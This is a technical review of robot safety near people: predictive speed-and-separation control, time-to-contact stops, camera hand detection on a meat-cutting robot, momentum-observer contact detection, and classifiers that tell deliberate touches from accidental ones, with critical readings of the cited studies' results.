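In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use a person's measured speed and acceleration to predict, 500 times a second, the smallest gap between person and robot that would occur during a stop. In a simulation of just over four hours, a UR10e arm repeated a pick-and-place job near a person whose movements had been recorded. The arm completed 789 laps at an average of 81% of its normal speed with the predictive controller, compared with 41 laps at 15% with a conventional monitor that assumed a human speed of 1.6 metres per second.

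Live measurement probably accounts for only part of this gain, because the predictive controller could also steer the arm off its path to avoid the person. It missed about 7% of the points it was supposed to reach, while the conventional monitor missed none. The real arm also sometimes moved towards the person when the predicted gap was already too small, because the person's movement had changed faster than the arm could reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the allowance C to deal with this, which would reduce the gain.

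### Time-to-contact

Time-to-contact is the time until two things touch if both keep their present speed and direction. For a hand moving straight at a robot, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so 30 centimetres at 0.6 metres per second gives half a second. Engineers have long used it for collision warnings in cars. *Time to Contact for Robot Safety Stop in Close Collaborative Tasks* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà, 2023) proposes it for robot arms that work within reach of a person, where a protective distance would stop the robot constantly.

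They treat the robot's gripper and the person's hand as spheres and solve for the time t at which the spheres touch:

|p + w·t| = r_robot + r_hand

Here p and w are the hand's position and velocity relative to the gripper, and the right-hand side is the sum of their two radii, 5 centimetres each. If the equation has no positive solution, the hand and gripper are on course to miss each other and the robot keeps moving. Otherwise, the robot stops once the smallest solution falls to 0.5 seconds, the assumed time for reacting and braking.

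Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used simulations to test whether a robot could safely stop later. The simulated robot moved at 0.2 metres per second, and they tried 1,000 random hand speeds in each of three situations. They compared their trigger with a simplified protective distance, which added the robot's and hand's speeds regardless of direction, multiplied the sum by 0.5 seconds, and left out the allowances.

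| Situation | Extra time the robot kept moving | Gap when the stop was triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and hand approach each other | 6% | 8% smaller |
| Robot follows a slower hand | 111% | 49% smaller |
| Faster hand follows the robot | 803% | 52% smaller |

The simulation produced no collisions, but it ended when the stop was triggered and did not include the braking. This matters most when the hand is following the robot. If a hand moves at 0.45 metres per second behind a robot moving at 0.2, the gap closes at 0.25 metres per second, so the stop begins when the gap is 12.5 centimetres. The closing speed then rises as the robot brakes. If the robot slows evenly over half a second, the hand hits it after about 0.4 seconds, before it has come to rest. The bump might be harmless at these speeds, but the stop was meant to bring the robot to rest before any contact.

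When the robot is following the hand, braking reduces the closing speed. But if the hand is moving away at 0.1 metres per second, the robot starts braking only 5 centimetres from it, which is too close if the hand suddenly turns back.

A second test used a real Kinova arm, again with a simulated person. The arm ended up 23% closer to its target than with the protective distance when it followed the hand, and 32% closer when the hand followed it. In a final demonstration, a real person wore a tracker on one hand and filled a tray together with the arm. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that their trigger "greatly improves productivity while slightly compromising safety", because moving time rose by a larger percentage than distance fell. But a percentage of time can't offset a percentage of distance, and halving the distance is a large loss. The tests show that the trigger delays stops,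 but they don't establish that the delay is safe.

### Hand detection on a meat-cutting robot

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) built a robot with a UR10 arm that holds an electric carving knife. Workers have to reach into the robot's workspace, for instance to reposition the meat, and two sensors can stop the robot.

The first sensor is an ordinary webcam above the table. Software looks for 21 points on each hand in the image, 60 times a second. When a hand is near the workspace, a light turns yellow. If any of the points enters the workspace or its immediate surroundings, the light turns red and the arm pauses until the software no longer finds a hand there.

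The second is a force sensor in the knife's mount. Bone, hooks and the table resist the blade more than meat does, so a force above the normal cutting range stops the arm and ends the cut. The sensor protects the equipment more than the worker, since a person's flesh is as soft as the meat and might not trigger a stop until the blade reached bone.

Five people tested the camera by reaching into the workspace ten times each, with no knife fitted. It detected the hand 47 times out of 50, or 94%, and gave no false alarms. With so few trials, the true share of missed hands could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%. At the measured 6%, a worker who reached in 100 times a shift would go undetected about six times.

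The average delay was 9.5 milliseconds, measured from when the software had found the hand, so it excludes the wait for the next image and the time to analyse it. The delay is so short that it probably also excludes some of the arm's braking.

The knife sensor detected artificial bones in all 20 trials, but the arm took 2.1 seconds on average to stop, and more than 4 seconds in three trials. Parekh and colleagues think the blade slid along the bone before the force reached the threshold, and suggest adjusting the threshold.

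After a demonstration with pork loin, 17 of 20 experts in robotics or meat processing preferred the automatic stop to an emergency stop button. A plant would need both, because the button still works when the camera misses a hand. The automatic stop halts the arm but does not switch off the electric blade, which Parekh and colleagues leave to future work.

### Passers-by, hidden hands and people already inside

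A passer-by who wants nothing from the robot is hard to handle, because a few steps in a different direction would put them in danger. A stop rule based on time-to-contact does not respond to them as long as their path misses the robot, but a person half a metre away who turns towards it at walking speed arrives in about 0.3 seconds. Slowing down is a better response, since it delays the robot only slightly if they walk on and lets it stop sooner if they turn.

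Bajrami and colleagues account for passers-by when they choose the size of the zone. A camera records several shifts, and software labels each person as working at the cell or passing through. The researchers then replay the recorded movements against each permissible zone, count the stops it would have caused, and weigh the time lost against the lower robot speed that a smaller zone requires. In one cell they reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, which are too few to generalise from. Once the new zone is in place, the scanner still stops the robot for everyone who enters it, regardless of the software's guess about their intention.

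A hidden hand is dangerous because the camera image can look the same as one with no hand in it. On the meat-cutting robot, a hand that slips under the meat could disappear from the overhead camera's view, and the arm might then resume by itself. It would be safer to assume that a hand that disappeared inside the workspace is still there until a sensor detects it leaving. A second camera at a different angle also helps, but the moving arm can block either view. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) tracked people with several laser scanners and added a check for areas the scanners couldn't see. Treating every such area as occupied is safe, but in a crowded cell the robot would hardly move.

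A person may still be inside the zone when the robot restarts. A light curtain detects people only as they cross it, so it misses someone who has walked through and is kneeling beside the robot. A scanner that covers the floor can keep the robot stopped while they are there, unless a table or a pallet hides them. A clear reading is therefore enough for an automatic restart only if the sensors cover every place a person could be. Otherwise someone has to check the zone first, as after an emergency stop. In the tray-filling demonstration, the arm stayed stopped until the person told it to continue.

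### What a learned person detector needs before it can carry a safety function

Unlike laser scanners, cameras with learned detectors can distinguish a person from a pallet and an arm from a head. Bricher and Müller tested four such detectors on a robot that tightened screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. When the worker came close, the robot slowed instead of stopping, to a speed at which contact should not injure them.

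| What the detector finds | Longest delay | Person's travel in that time | Largest position error | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.77 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.42 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |

The job took 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner, so the best detectors cut the time by about 15%. The slowest detector did as well as the fastest, probably because it located people more precisely. The test involved one worker and one task, and Bricher and Müller say their system is not ready to be used as a safety device.

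The delay used was the longest seen in five minutes of measurement, but the functional safety standards ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 require a validated worst case that includes hardware faults and irregular communication. The position errors, some of which exceeded half a metre at distances of 5 metres or more, need a similar upper limit so that the allowances can cover them.

Missed people are harder to deal with. A learned detector can overlook somebody while every component is working, for example because of an unusual posture, and one of the tested detectors found no person at certain poses. To show by testing alone that a detector meets the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million failure-free hours. That is equivalent to running a thousand cameras for four months. The tests would also have to include the clothing,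 lighting and postures of the real workplace, and a retrained detector would need new evidence.

The system also has to detect its own faults and stop the robot. A frozen image of an empty cell is particularly dangerous, because the system could let the robot move while a person is inside. Bricher and Müller recommend several cameras that check each other.

Vision-based protective devices can be certified. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a specification for them, IEC TS 61496-4-3, in 2022, and Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people have begun to reach the market. But a certificate covers a particular device under stated conditions, so it doesn't extend to a webcam running a freely available hand detector.

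An uncertified detector can still be useful if it can only make the robot more cautious. It might slow the arm when somebody approaches, while a certified scanner independently enforces the protective distance. If the detector misses a person, the robot is still as safe as it was with the scanner alone. Bajrami and colleagues went further and gave their camera no influence on the robot, and the two companies would not otherwise have allowed it into their working cells.

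## How a robot detects touch

Anyone who works beside a robot arm all day will sometimes touch it, however well the scanners and cameras work. Most arms have no touch sensors on their surface, so their software infers contact from forces inside the arm. These forces also change whenever the arm speeds up, lifts something or warms up. The software has to distinguish a light touch from these changes, ideally within a few hundredths of a second.

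### Where to measure a touch

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Effort of each motor | Light touches, which friction in the gears can hide |
| Joint torque sensor | Torque on the arm's side of each gearbox | Pushes that load the arm's structure but turn no joint |
| Force sensor at the wrist | Force and torque on the tool | Contact with the forearm, elbow or upper arm |
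| Pressure-sensitive skin | Pressure on the covered surface | Contact with bare patches, the tool or the load |

Detecting touch from motor current requires almost no extra hardware, because the motor drives already measure the current and a motor's torque is roughly proportional to it. But the gearbox reduces the contact torque that reaches the motor. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017), a survey of contact detection, describes experiments on lightweight arms with gear ratios between 100:1 and 160:1. A contact that produces 2 newton-metres (Nm) of torque at such a joint reaches the motor as 0.02 Nm at most. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoPRE* that scaling errors, temperature and friction all distort torque estimates derived from current. They worked with two arms that have no torque sensors, one of them on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

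A joint torque sensor avoids most of the friction because it sits on the arm's side of the gearbox. It still can't register a push that turns no joint. If the arm is straight and somebody pushes its hand directly towards the shoulder, the structure carries the load and the readings barely change. There may also be too few readings to work out where the contact is. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) adds a force sensor to a robot leg with two joints because the two torque readings can't determine three unknowns, the contact's position and the two components of its force.

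A wrist sensor measures contact with the tool directly, but it does not detect contact with the arm between the wrist and the base. The force sensor in the meat-cutting robot's knife mount, for example, would not register the robot's elbow hitting a worker. Software can instead estimate the force on the tool from the joint torques, but *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) reports that this takes more care than using a wrist sensor, because errors in the mathematical model of the arm carry into the estimate.

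Touch-sensitive skin sometimes responds sooner than joint sensors, and it can show where the contact is. But it has to cover every surface that might hit someone, which means more wiring and more parts that can fail. Haddadin and colleagues consider detection without skin more practical and reliable, though they developed such methods themselves, and two of these went into commercial arms.

Designers can also combine sensors. The robot hand in *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) registers contact if either its touch sensors or its joint-based estimate indicates it. This catches touches that one of them misses, but a false alarm from either also registers as contact.

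### The momentum observer

Many robots detect contact with a momentum observer, an algorithm that estimates external torque without measuring acceleration. It dates from the mid-2000s, and commercial arms from KUKA and Franka Emika use it.

A robot arm can detect touch through changes in its momentum. A torque changes a body's angular momentum, just as a force changes ordinary momentum. The software uses the motors' torque and the calculated effect of gravity to predict how the arm's momentum should change. If the momentum changes differently, something outside the arm is probably pushing on it.

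The starting point is the equation of motion for an arm:

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_ext

Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their velocities and q̈ for their accelerations. M(q) is the arm's inertia, which depends on its pose because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The term with C covers centrifugal and Coriolis effects, and g(q) is the torque due to gravity. The right side contains the motor torque τ and the external torque τ_ext. The equation leaves out friction for now.

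Solving this equation directly for τ_ext requires the acceleration, but most arms measure only joint angles. Software can calculate velocity from the change in angle, and acceleration from the change in velocity, but each step magnifies the small errors in the angle readings. After two steps, the noise can hide a light touch.

The momentum observer avoids the second step. The arm's momentum is:

p = M(q)q̇

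By the product rule, it changes at the rate ṗ = M(q)q̈ + Ṁ(q)q̇. The equation of motion gives an expression for M(q)q̈, and substituting it removes the acceleration:

ṗ = τ + τ_ext − C(q,q̇)q̇ − g(q) + Ṁ(q)q̇

For robot arms, Ṁ equals C plus its transpose Cᵀ if C is written in the standard form, so this simplifies to:

ṗ = τ + τ_ext + C(q,q̇)ᵀq̇ − g(q)

The software can now calculate every term on the right except τ_ext from the joint angles, velocities and motor torques. It keeps a running prediction of the momentum, p̂, which starts at the true value. The gap between the actual and predicted momentum, multiplied by a gain K, is the residual r:

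r = K(p − p̂)

The residual also serves as the current estimate of the external torque, so the software uses it in place of τ_ext when it updates the prediction:

dp̂/dt = τ + r + C(q,q̇)ᵀq̇ − g(q)

When the predicted rate is subtracted from the actual one, all the known terms cancel:

ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

The residual therefore moves towards the external torque, quickly when the gap is large and more slowly as it closes. It is a smoothed copy of the external torque, with a time lag of about 1/K.

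### One joint, one sudden contact

Suppose a joint has a gain of 50 per second, and a contact suddenly adds 10 Nm and stays there. The residual then follows:

r(t) = 10·(1 − e^(−50t))

The detection time depends on the threshold that the residual has to cross:

| Threshold | Time to detection | Travel at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Nm | 4.5 ms | 1.1 mm |
| 4 Nm | 10 ms | 2.6 mm |
| 8 Nm | 32 ms | 8 mm |
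| 10 Nm | Never | – |

Doubling the threshold from 4 to 8 Nm more than triples the delay, because the residual rises more slowly as it approaches 10 Nm. A contact of only 4 Nm would never trigger the 4 Nm threshold.

Real contacts build up more gradually. If the torque rises steadily to 10 Nm over 100 milliseconds, it passes 2 Nm after 20 milliseconds, but the residual doesn't reach 2 Nm until about 37 milliseconds.

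A higher gain shortens the lag but lets more noise through. In simulated impacts with a human head, Haddadin and colleagues found that the gain should be at least 500 per second for the residual to rise almost immediately. On their real arms, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second. At those gains, the residual takes between 7 and 20 milliseconds to reach the 4 Nm threshold after the 10 Nm contact begins.

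### Which link the person touched

An arm with seven joints has seven residuals, and their pattern shows roughly where the contact is. A push on the fourth link from the base puts torque on joints 1 to 4 but not on joints 5 to 7, which are further out. The push also jolts the outer links, but the observer accounts for their inertia, so the residuals of joints 5 to 7 stay near zero. The software therefore finds the outermost joint whose residual has crossed its threshold and identifies the link just beyond it as the one touched.

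The rule can give the wrong link. If the push on the fourth link passes through the axis of joint 4, that joint's residual stays at zero and the contact seems closer to the base than it is.

With at least six joints between the base and the contact, the software can often work out the point of contact. The residuals give the force and its turning effect, which together define a line through the link. The line crosses the link's surface in two places, and because a collision pushes on the link, the contact is where the force points into the surface. This calculation assumes a single contact that pushes without twisting. If two people push from opposite sides, their forces could partly cancel out.

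### Residuals without contact

The residual is rarely exactly zero, even when nobody is near the robot, because the model and sensors are imperfect. A nonzero residual therefore does not by itself mean contact.

Friction is a common cause of false touch readings, especially on arms that rely on motor current. A momentum observer counts any torque missing from its model as an outside force, and friction changes with temperature, load and wear. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) compares the observer's output for a simulated and a real arm that follow the same circle with nothing touching them. It concludes that a conventional momentum observer can't reliably replace a force sensor, because its model leaves out friction and other effects.

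A wrong payload setting has a similar effect. If the gripper holds 1 kilogram more than the software is set for, 80 centimetres horizontally from the shoulder, the extra weight puts nearly 8 Nm on that joint. This would trip a 4 Nm threshold with nobody touching the arm. The error could also hide a real contact, because a person pushing up on the gripper with 10 newtons would cancel the extra weight.

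Noise in the torque and velocity readings makes the residual jitter, and a higher gain amplifies the jitter. Fast motion also disturbs the residual because errors in the modelled inertia have a larger effect when the arm accelerates hard. A torque reading that arrives a millisecond late also causes error, because the software compares it with a movement that has already changed. In a simulation by Haddadin and colleagues, delays and filters in the torque and velocity signals disturbed the residual more than most other errors.

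### Fixed, speed-dependent and learned thresholds

The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the robot without contact, record the largest residual at each joint and add a margin. This prevents most false alarms if the recorded movements cover what the robot will do later. But the largest residual from the fastest movement then sets the threshold for slow movements too, so the robot misses much lighter touches that it could have detected when moving slowly.

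A speed-dependent threshold rises with the joint's velocity, for example from 2 Nm at standstill to 6 Nm at full speed. With the gain and contact from the worked example, detection would take 4.5 milliseconds at the lower threshold and 18 milliseconds at the higher one. The robot would be more sensitive at low speed, but it would take longest to detect contact when the arm is moving fastest.

A robot can also filter out slow changes in the residual, since a wrong payload or poorly modelled friction tends to change it more slowly than a hard impact does. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, used such a filter to lower their thresholds from 10% to 5% of each joint's maximum torque. The filter also removes the signal of a slow squeeze, so the robot must monitor the unfiltered residual too.

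Some detectors learn what torque to expect during normal motion, while others learn to recognise contact from recorded examples. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) describes systems that combine a momentum observer with a neural network or another classifier, which avoids tuning a threshold by hand. Such systems may do worse on contacts unlike those in their training data.

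A robot that learns the expected torque still needs a threshold, as one comparison by Zhu and colleagues shows. They first calibrated a neural network's threshold on contact-free repetitions of a single pushing movement, and the network detected every push in the strongest group. When they added more varied movements to the calibration, the threshold rose to about two and a half times as high, and the network missed every push in the test.

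### Early experiments on lightweight arms

Much of the early work used lightweight arms from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which have a torque sensor in every joint. Crash tests soon showed that some impacts end too quickly for any reaction to soften them. According to Haddadin and colleagues, hard impacts with a dummy's head lasted only 4 to 10 milliseconds, though detection could still help in impacts with softer body parts.

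In the 2017 survey, Haddadin and colleagues measured how quickly a robot arm detected hitting a dummy's head at 2 metres per second. The detector responded about 5 milliseconds into a contact that lasted about 10 milliseconds. Much of the delay came from the springiness of the arm, which has to flex before the joint sensors register the blow, so a faster algorithm can't remove that part.

In another experiment, a person blocked a moving arm by hitting its fourth link with a hand. Each joint's threshold was 5% of its maximum torque, or 9 Nm at the two joints nearest the base, 4 Nm at the next two and 1.75 Nm at the last three. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, so the software correctly identified the fourth link, and the arm came to rest in about 200 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues report no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace, but they don't say how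 long they ran it. Someone touching the arm 20 centimetres from one of the two joints nearest the base has to push with 45 newtons to reach that joint's 9 Nm threshold.

In tests, the observer also correctly estimated the weight of a 2.4-kilogram mass that the controller had no information about. When the researchers placed a 1-kilogram mass at six different points beyond the wrist of a stationary arm, the software located it to within 0.4 to 1.2 centimetres.

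A simpler detector, which tracks the arm's energy instead of its momentum, missed pushes on an arm at rest and pushes at right angles to the arm's movement, because such forces transfer no energy to the arm. The momentum observer can detect both. These experiments showed that the momentum observer worked on real arms, but they were mostly single demonstrations and give no rate of missed contacts.

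### Faster detection with an inertial sensor

More recent experiments have measured how gain, threshold and delay affect one another. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues, 2025) used a parallel robot, in which three jointed legs move a shared platform. Its motors stay in the base, so the moving parts are light and can move fast with little kinetic energy.

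The robot hit a fixed obstacle with its platform and with both links of a leg, and clamped the obstacle between the links. For each gain, the researchers set the force threshold at twice the largest false reading during contact-free motion.

| Detector | Force threshold | Platform | First link | Second link | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, gain 20 | 13 N | 12 ms | 14 ms | 34 ms | 41 ms |
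| Observer, gain 100 | 22 N | 6 ms | 10 ms | 24 ms | 41 ms |
| Observer, gain 200 | 43 N | 6 ms | 11 ms | Not detected | Not detected |
| Observer, gain 500 | 108 N | 6 ms | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| With inertial sensor | 29 N | 3 ms | 6 ms | 17 ms | 39 ms |

Raising the observer's gain from 20 to 100 mostly improved detection. Above 100, the extra noise raised the threshold so much that the observer detected fewer contacts, and none sooner. The detector with a gain of 20 triggered the robot's reaction in every test, so a contact marked "not detected" might have crossed the higher threshold later if the robot had kept pushing.

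The last row uses an inexpensive inertial sensor on the platform to estimate acceleration, so the software can solve the equation of motion for the external force directly, without the observer's lag. Mohammad and colleagues report delays up to 50% shorter than with an observer that has the same 29-newton threshold. Compared with the observer at a gain of 100, the sensor shortened the delay by 3 to 7 milliseconds in the collisions but only 2 in the clamping test. An ordinary arm with a chain of joints would typically need several of these sensors, often one per link.

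Acceleration data can shorten the delay on humanoids too. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) compares ways of estimating how hard someone is pushing a humanoid that has no force sensors. With a carefully tuned momentum observer, the robot responded after 30 to 40 milliseconds. With an estimator that also used joint accelerations and the robot's inertial sensor, it responded after 10 to 15. The faster estimator let the robot hold its position against pushes 95 to 97% as strong as those it could withstand when given the true force, compared with 85 to 88% for the momentum observer.

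### Detection rates

*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) used the same parallel robot without the inertial sensor. The study recorded 72 collisions and clamping contacts, the largest set among these studies, at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. The observer detected all of them within 10 to 100 milliseconds. It detected contacts with a higher peak force sooner because the force rose faster.

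The robot detected all 72 contacts, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%. Every contact was with the same fixed obstacle, and the robot's motors have no gears, so there was less friction to distort the observer's estimates than on most arms. The largest false reading during a contact-free test run was 5 newtons, half the detection threshold, but Mohammad and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for longer use.

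Neural networks then classified each contact, but made more errors. They correctly labelled 85% of collisions and 80% of clamping cases in the test data, and identified the part of the robot involved in a collision 84% of the time. They handle only one contact at a time.

Light touches are harder to detect, especially with cheap hardware. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on contact-free motion to predict torque, which it compares with the torque estimated from motor current. It ignores the last three readings of the robot's state when predicting torque, because a contact could affect those readings and shift the prediction, partly masking the contact. The detector also gives less weight to joints whose torque is hard to predict.

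Each arm pushed stacks of books 45 times, at up to 6 centimetres per second. The stacks took between 1.5 and 5.5 newtons to start sliding.

| Arm | Pushes detected | Weakest push with at least 90% detection | Time in false alarm, varied motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX L5 | 74% | 3.5 N | 3.3% |
| Unitree G1, right arm | 82% | 5.5 N | 0.9% |

Two simpler detectors found none of the pushes on the ARX arm, and 16% and 42% of them on the G1. The new detector found more, but still missed between a fifth and a quarter of the pushes. Its false alarm rate on the ARX arm was 3.3%, or two minutes in every hour of varied motion. A more permissive threshold raised detection on that arm to 96%, but false alarms then took up 12% of the time. On the G1, a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.14% of the time but lowered detection to 59%.

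Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the detection delay directly, but it appears to be long. On the G1, they normally counted a push as detected if the alarm came within half a second of the estimated moment of contact. When they allowed only a tenth of a second, the share of detected pushes dropped from 82% to 21%. The alarm requires three suspicious readings in a row, and the readings on that arm come 20 milliseconds apart, so confirmation alone takes at least 40 milliseconds. The detector may be fast enough to keep a robot from knocking over a cup, as it did in one demonstration, but a hard impact would be over before the alarm.

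## Telling a deliberate touch from an accidental one

A contact detector can show that something has touched the arm, and often which link, but not why. The reason matters because the robot should respond differently to a worker who pushes the arm aside to move it than to one who backs into it by accident.

A touch is deliberate if the person makes it to express a wish about the robot's motion, for instance that the arm should stop, move over or hold a part lower. Any other touch is accidental, even absent-mindedly resting an elbow on the arm while knowing it is there.

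Sensors can't measure a person's intent, so the robot's software has to infer it. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) defines intent as the underlying variables that help predict a partner's next movements and forces. It notes that robots often have to infer these variables from partial information and under tight deadlines.

### Why force and duration are not enough

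Three cases, with made-up but plausible values, show the difficulty:

| What happens | Peak force | Duration | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker stumbles and leans on the arm to regain their balance | 80 N | 1 s | Nothing from the robot |
| A worker shoves the arm away in alarm | 80 N | 0.2 s | The arm to get away from them |
| A worker taps the arm to pause it | 10 N | 0.1 s | A pause |

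A robot can't tell from contact force alone whether a person stumbled into it or shoved it on purpose. A light touch isn't reliably deliberate either, because when someone walks past, their hip can brush the robot's arm with a force of 10 newtons.

A rule based on duration does no better. A robot that treated long contacts as deliberate would mistake the stumble for guidance and follow the falling worker's weight, and it would dismiss the shove and the tap as bumps. Combining force and duration doesn't help either, because an arm that swings into somebody's back may also produce 80 newtons for 0.2 seconds.

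### What else the software can use

| Signal | Typical of a deliberate touch | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Rise time | The force builds up gradually | A shove in alarm rises as sharply as a collision |
| Frequency content | Mostly slow changes | A tap is as abrupt as a bump |
| Location | On the gripper or a handle | People also bump into the gripper |
| Direction | Steady, towards where the person wants the arm | A stumbling person may also push steadily one way |
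| Task context | The robot is waiting for a touch | Somebody else may bump into it at that moment |

Rise time and frequency content are closely related, because a force that changes abruptly contains more high frequencies. In *An Online Robot Collision Detection and Identification Scheme*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues recorded both kinds of contact on a KUKA arm. The collisions typically lasted less than 200 milliseconds and were strong between 10 and 20 hertz. The deliberate contacts lasted about 400 milliseconds and stayed mostly below 10 hertz.

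The direction of the contact force can rule out some explanations for a touch. When a robot arm runs into somebody who is standing still, the force opposes the arm's motion. A force that speeds the arm up must come from something that is moving, but the touch may still be accidental, as when a person trips.

Context can be the strongest clue. In a handover, the person is expected to pull on the object, so the robot can let go as soon as its joints register the pull. The same pull halfway through a transport movement would more likely be accidental. *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation* (2020) suggests using the current step of the robot's program to tell intended contacts from unintended ones. Haddadin and colleagues likewise write in their survey that software can detect, locate and measure a contact without knowing the task, but needs the context to interpret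 it.

Touches are harder to classify when a robot wipes, polishes or assembles things, because it is constantly touching its surroundings. *Detection of Collaboration and Collision Events during Contact Task Execution* (Franzel, Eiband and Lee) therefore separates task contact from both human interaction and collisions.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns to label contacts from recorded examples whose labels are already known. To produce these, Zhang and colleagues had seven people touch the end of the KUKA arm while it moved. To imitate accidents, they struck it fast and hard with a soft hammer. For deliberate contacts, they pushed it more gently with a gloved hand. A second person noted the type and time of each contact. The researchers recorded 6,718 collisions and 7,346 deliberate contacts, and added 13,633 stretches without contact.

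Each example is 300 milliseconds of torque readings, which the software reduces to 36 numbers, such as the average torque at a joint and the balance of energy above and below 10 hertz. A small neural network trained on three quarters of the examples correctly labelled 96.5% of the rest.

That test gave the network the first 300 milliseconds of each contact, by which time most collisions were over. When only the last 50 of the 300 milliseconds included the contact, the network did much worse:

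| True type and label | After 50 ms of contact | After 300 ms of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, labelled deliberate | 32% | 94% |
| Deliberate, labelled no contact | 68% | 6% |
| Collision, labelled collision | 72% | 96% |
| Collision, labelled deliberate | 24% | 1% |

A robot that acted on the early label would have treated about a quarter of the hammer blows as requests.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined five successive labels. Four votes for a collision stop the arm. If there are fewer, two votes for a deliberate contact let the person guide it by hand. On new recordings, the scheme correctly identified 240 of 242 collisions and all 225 deliberate contacts, and the researchers report that it responds within 20 milliseconds. But they counted a contact as correctly identified if the right label came at any time before it ended, so the 99.6% accuracy doesn't apply to the first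 20 milliseconds. The five labels also come a millisecond apart and rest on almost the same readings, so they are likely to be wrong together. The researchers nevertheless treated them as independent when calculating the scheme's confidence.

Using a hammer blow to represent accidental contact is a larger problem. The test shows that the software can distinguish a hammer blow from a gloved push, but a stumbling worker who leans on the arm resembles the push, and a worker who shoves it in alarm may resemble the blow. Researchers can't easily collect data from real accidents, and a bump that a volunteer has agreed to isn't accidental.

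### New people and new poses

People also differ in how they touch a robot. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) trained one neural network to detect contact on a Kinova arm and a second to decide whether it was intentional. The second network, trained on about five minutes of recordings from one person, labelled 89% of readings correctly for that person but only 82% for four others. For those four, it labelled roughly 30% of the readings from accidental contacts as intentional.

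Many of these errors probably occur at the start of a contact, when the network has received little data. In a demonstration, the network took up to a second to recognise an intentional contact, long enough for an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second to travel 25 centimetres.

The label determines what the Kinova arm does. If somebody intentionally pushes the gripper, the arm lets them steer it. A push further up changes the arm's posture while the gripper continues its job, which is useful when an elbow is in the way. After accidental contact, the arm moves away until it is about 40 centimetres from the person.

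Other systems choose between stopping and yielding. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes a method that combines motor currents with a force sensor at the end of the arm, so that the robot can stop after an accidental collision and yield to an intentional contact. The combination probably also helps to locate the touch, since a push on the forearm affects the motor currents but not the force sensor. In a user study of a framework with these two inputs, the robot reacted within the 50 milliseconds its designers allowed. This result doesn't show how often the framework picks the right response.

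### Touch as a command

Some robots give different touches different meanings. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* tested whether a Franka arm could tell a tap, a push and a grab apart without added sensors. One of the best networks identified 96% of the detected gestures correctly, even in a pose missing from its training data. It took about 50 milliseconds to detect a touch.

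Taps caused the most trouble for weaker networks. One that used the raw readings, without first breaking them down by frequency, missed 10% of taps in a familiar pose and 46% in a new one. A worker tapping to pause that robot would often have to tap again.

Even the better network wrongly reported contact in about 4% of the readings taken when nobody was touching the arm. The study had no category for accidents, so a bump with the right profile would count as a tap. Such a mistake delays the robot by a few seconds if a tap means "pause", but if it means "continue", the robot could start moving because somebody backed into it.

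People can touch a humanoid in more places and mean more things by it. In a demonstration in *SixthSense* (2026), a person pulls a humanoid's arm to ask it to stand up. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) used virtual reality to study how people touch a humanoid to get its attention or correct its arm. The virtual robot stopped its base or its arm as soon as they touched it.

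### Pushes that change the path

A person may want the robot to finish its job in a different way. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) presents a planner for this. A Franka arm was helping to take computers apart, and something blocked its camera's view of a computer case in its path. A person who saw the problem briefly pushed the arm, and it went around the case and continued to its original goal.

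The planner first estimates the force and location of the push from the joint torques. It then shifts the path ahead in the direction of the push:

Δx = α·min(F, F_max)

Here Δx is the size of the shift, F is the average force over a short interval, and α is the shift in centimetres per newton. The cap F_max limits the effect of a very hard push. The force also determines how much of the remaining path changes. The shift grows smoothly from zero, peaks halfway along the affected stretch and shrinks back to zero, so the arm doesn't jerk.

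A person steered the arm around an upright case with one sideways push, and over a case lying flat with one upward push. In a third trial, the person pushed earlier, and the new path might still have hit the case. They pushed twice more, the last time hard. Because a hard push makes the detour wider and longer, the arm overshot, and the person had to push it down again to bring it back sooner.

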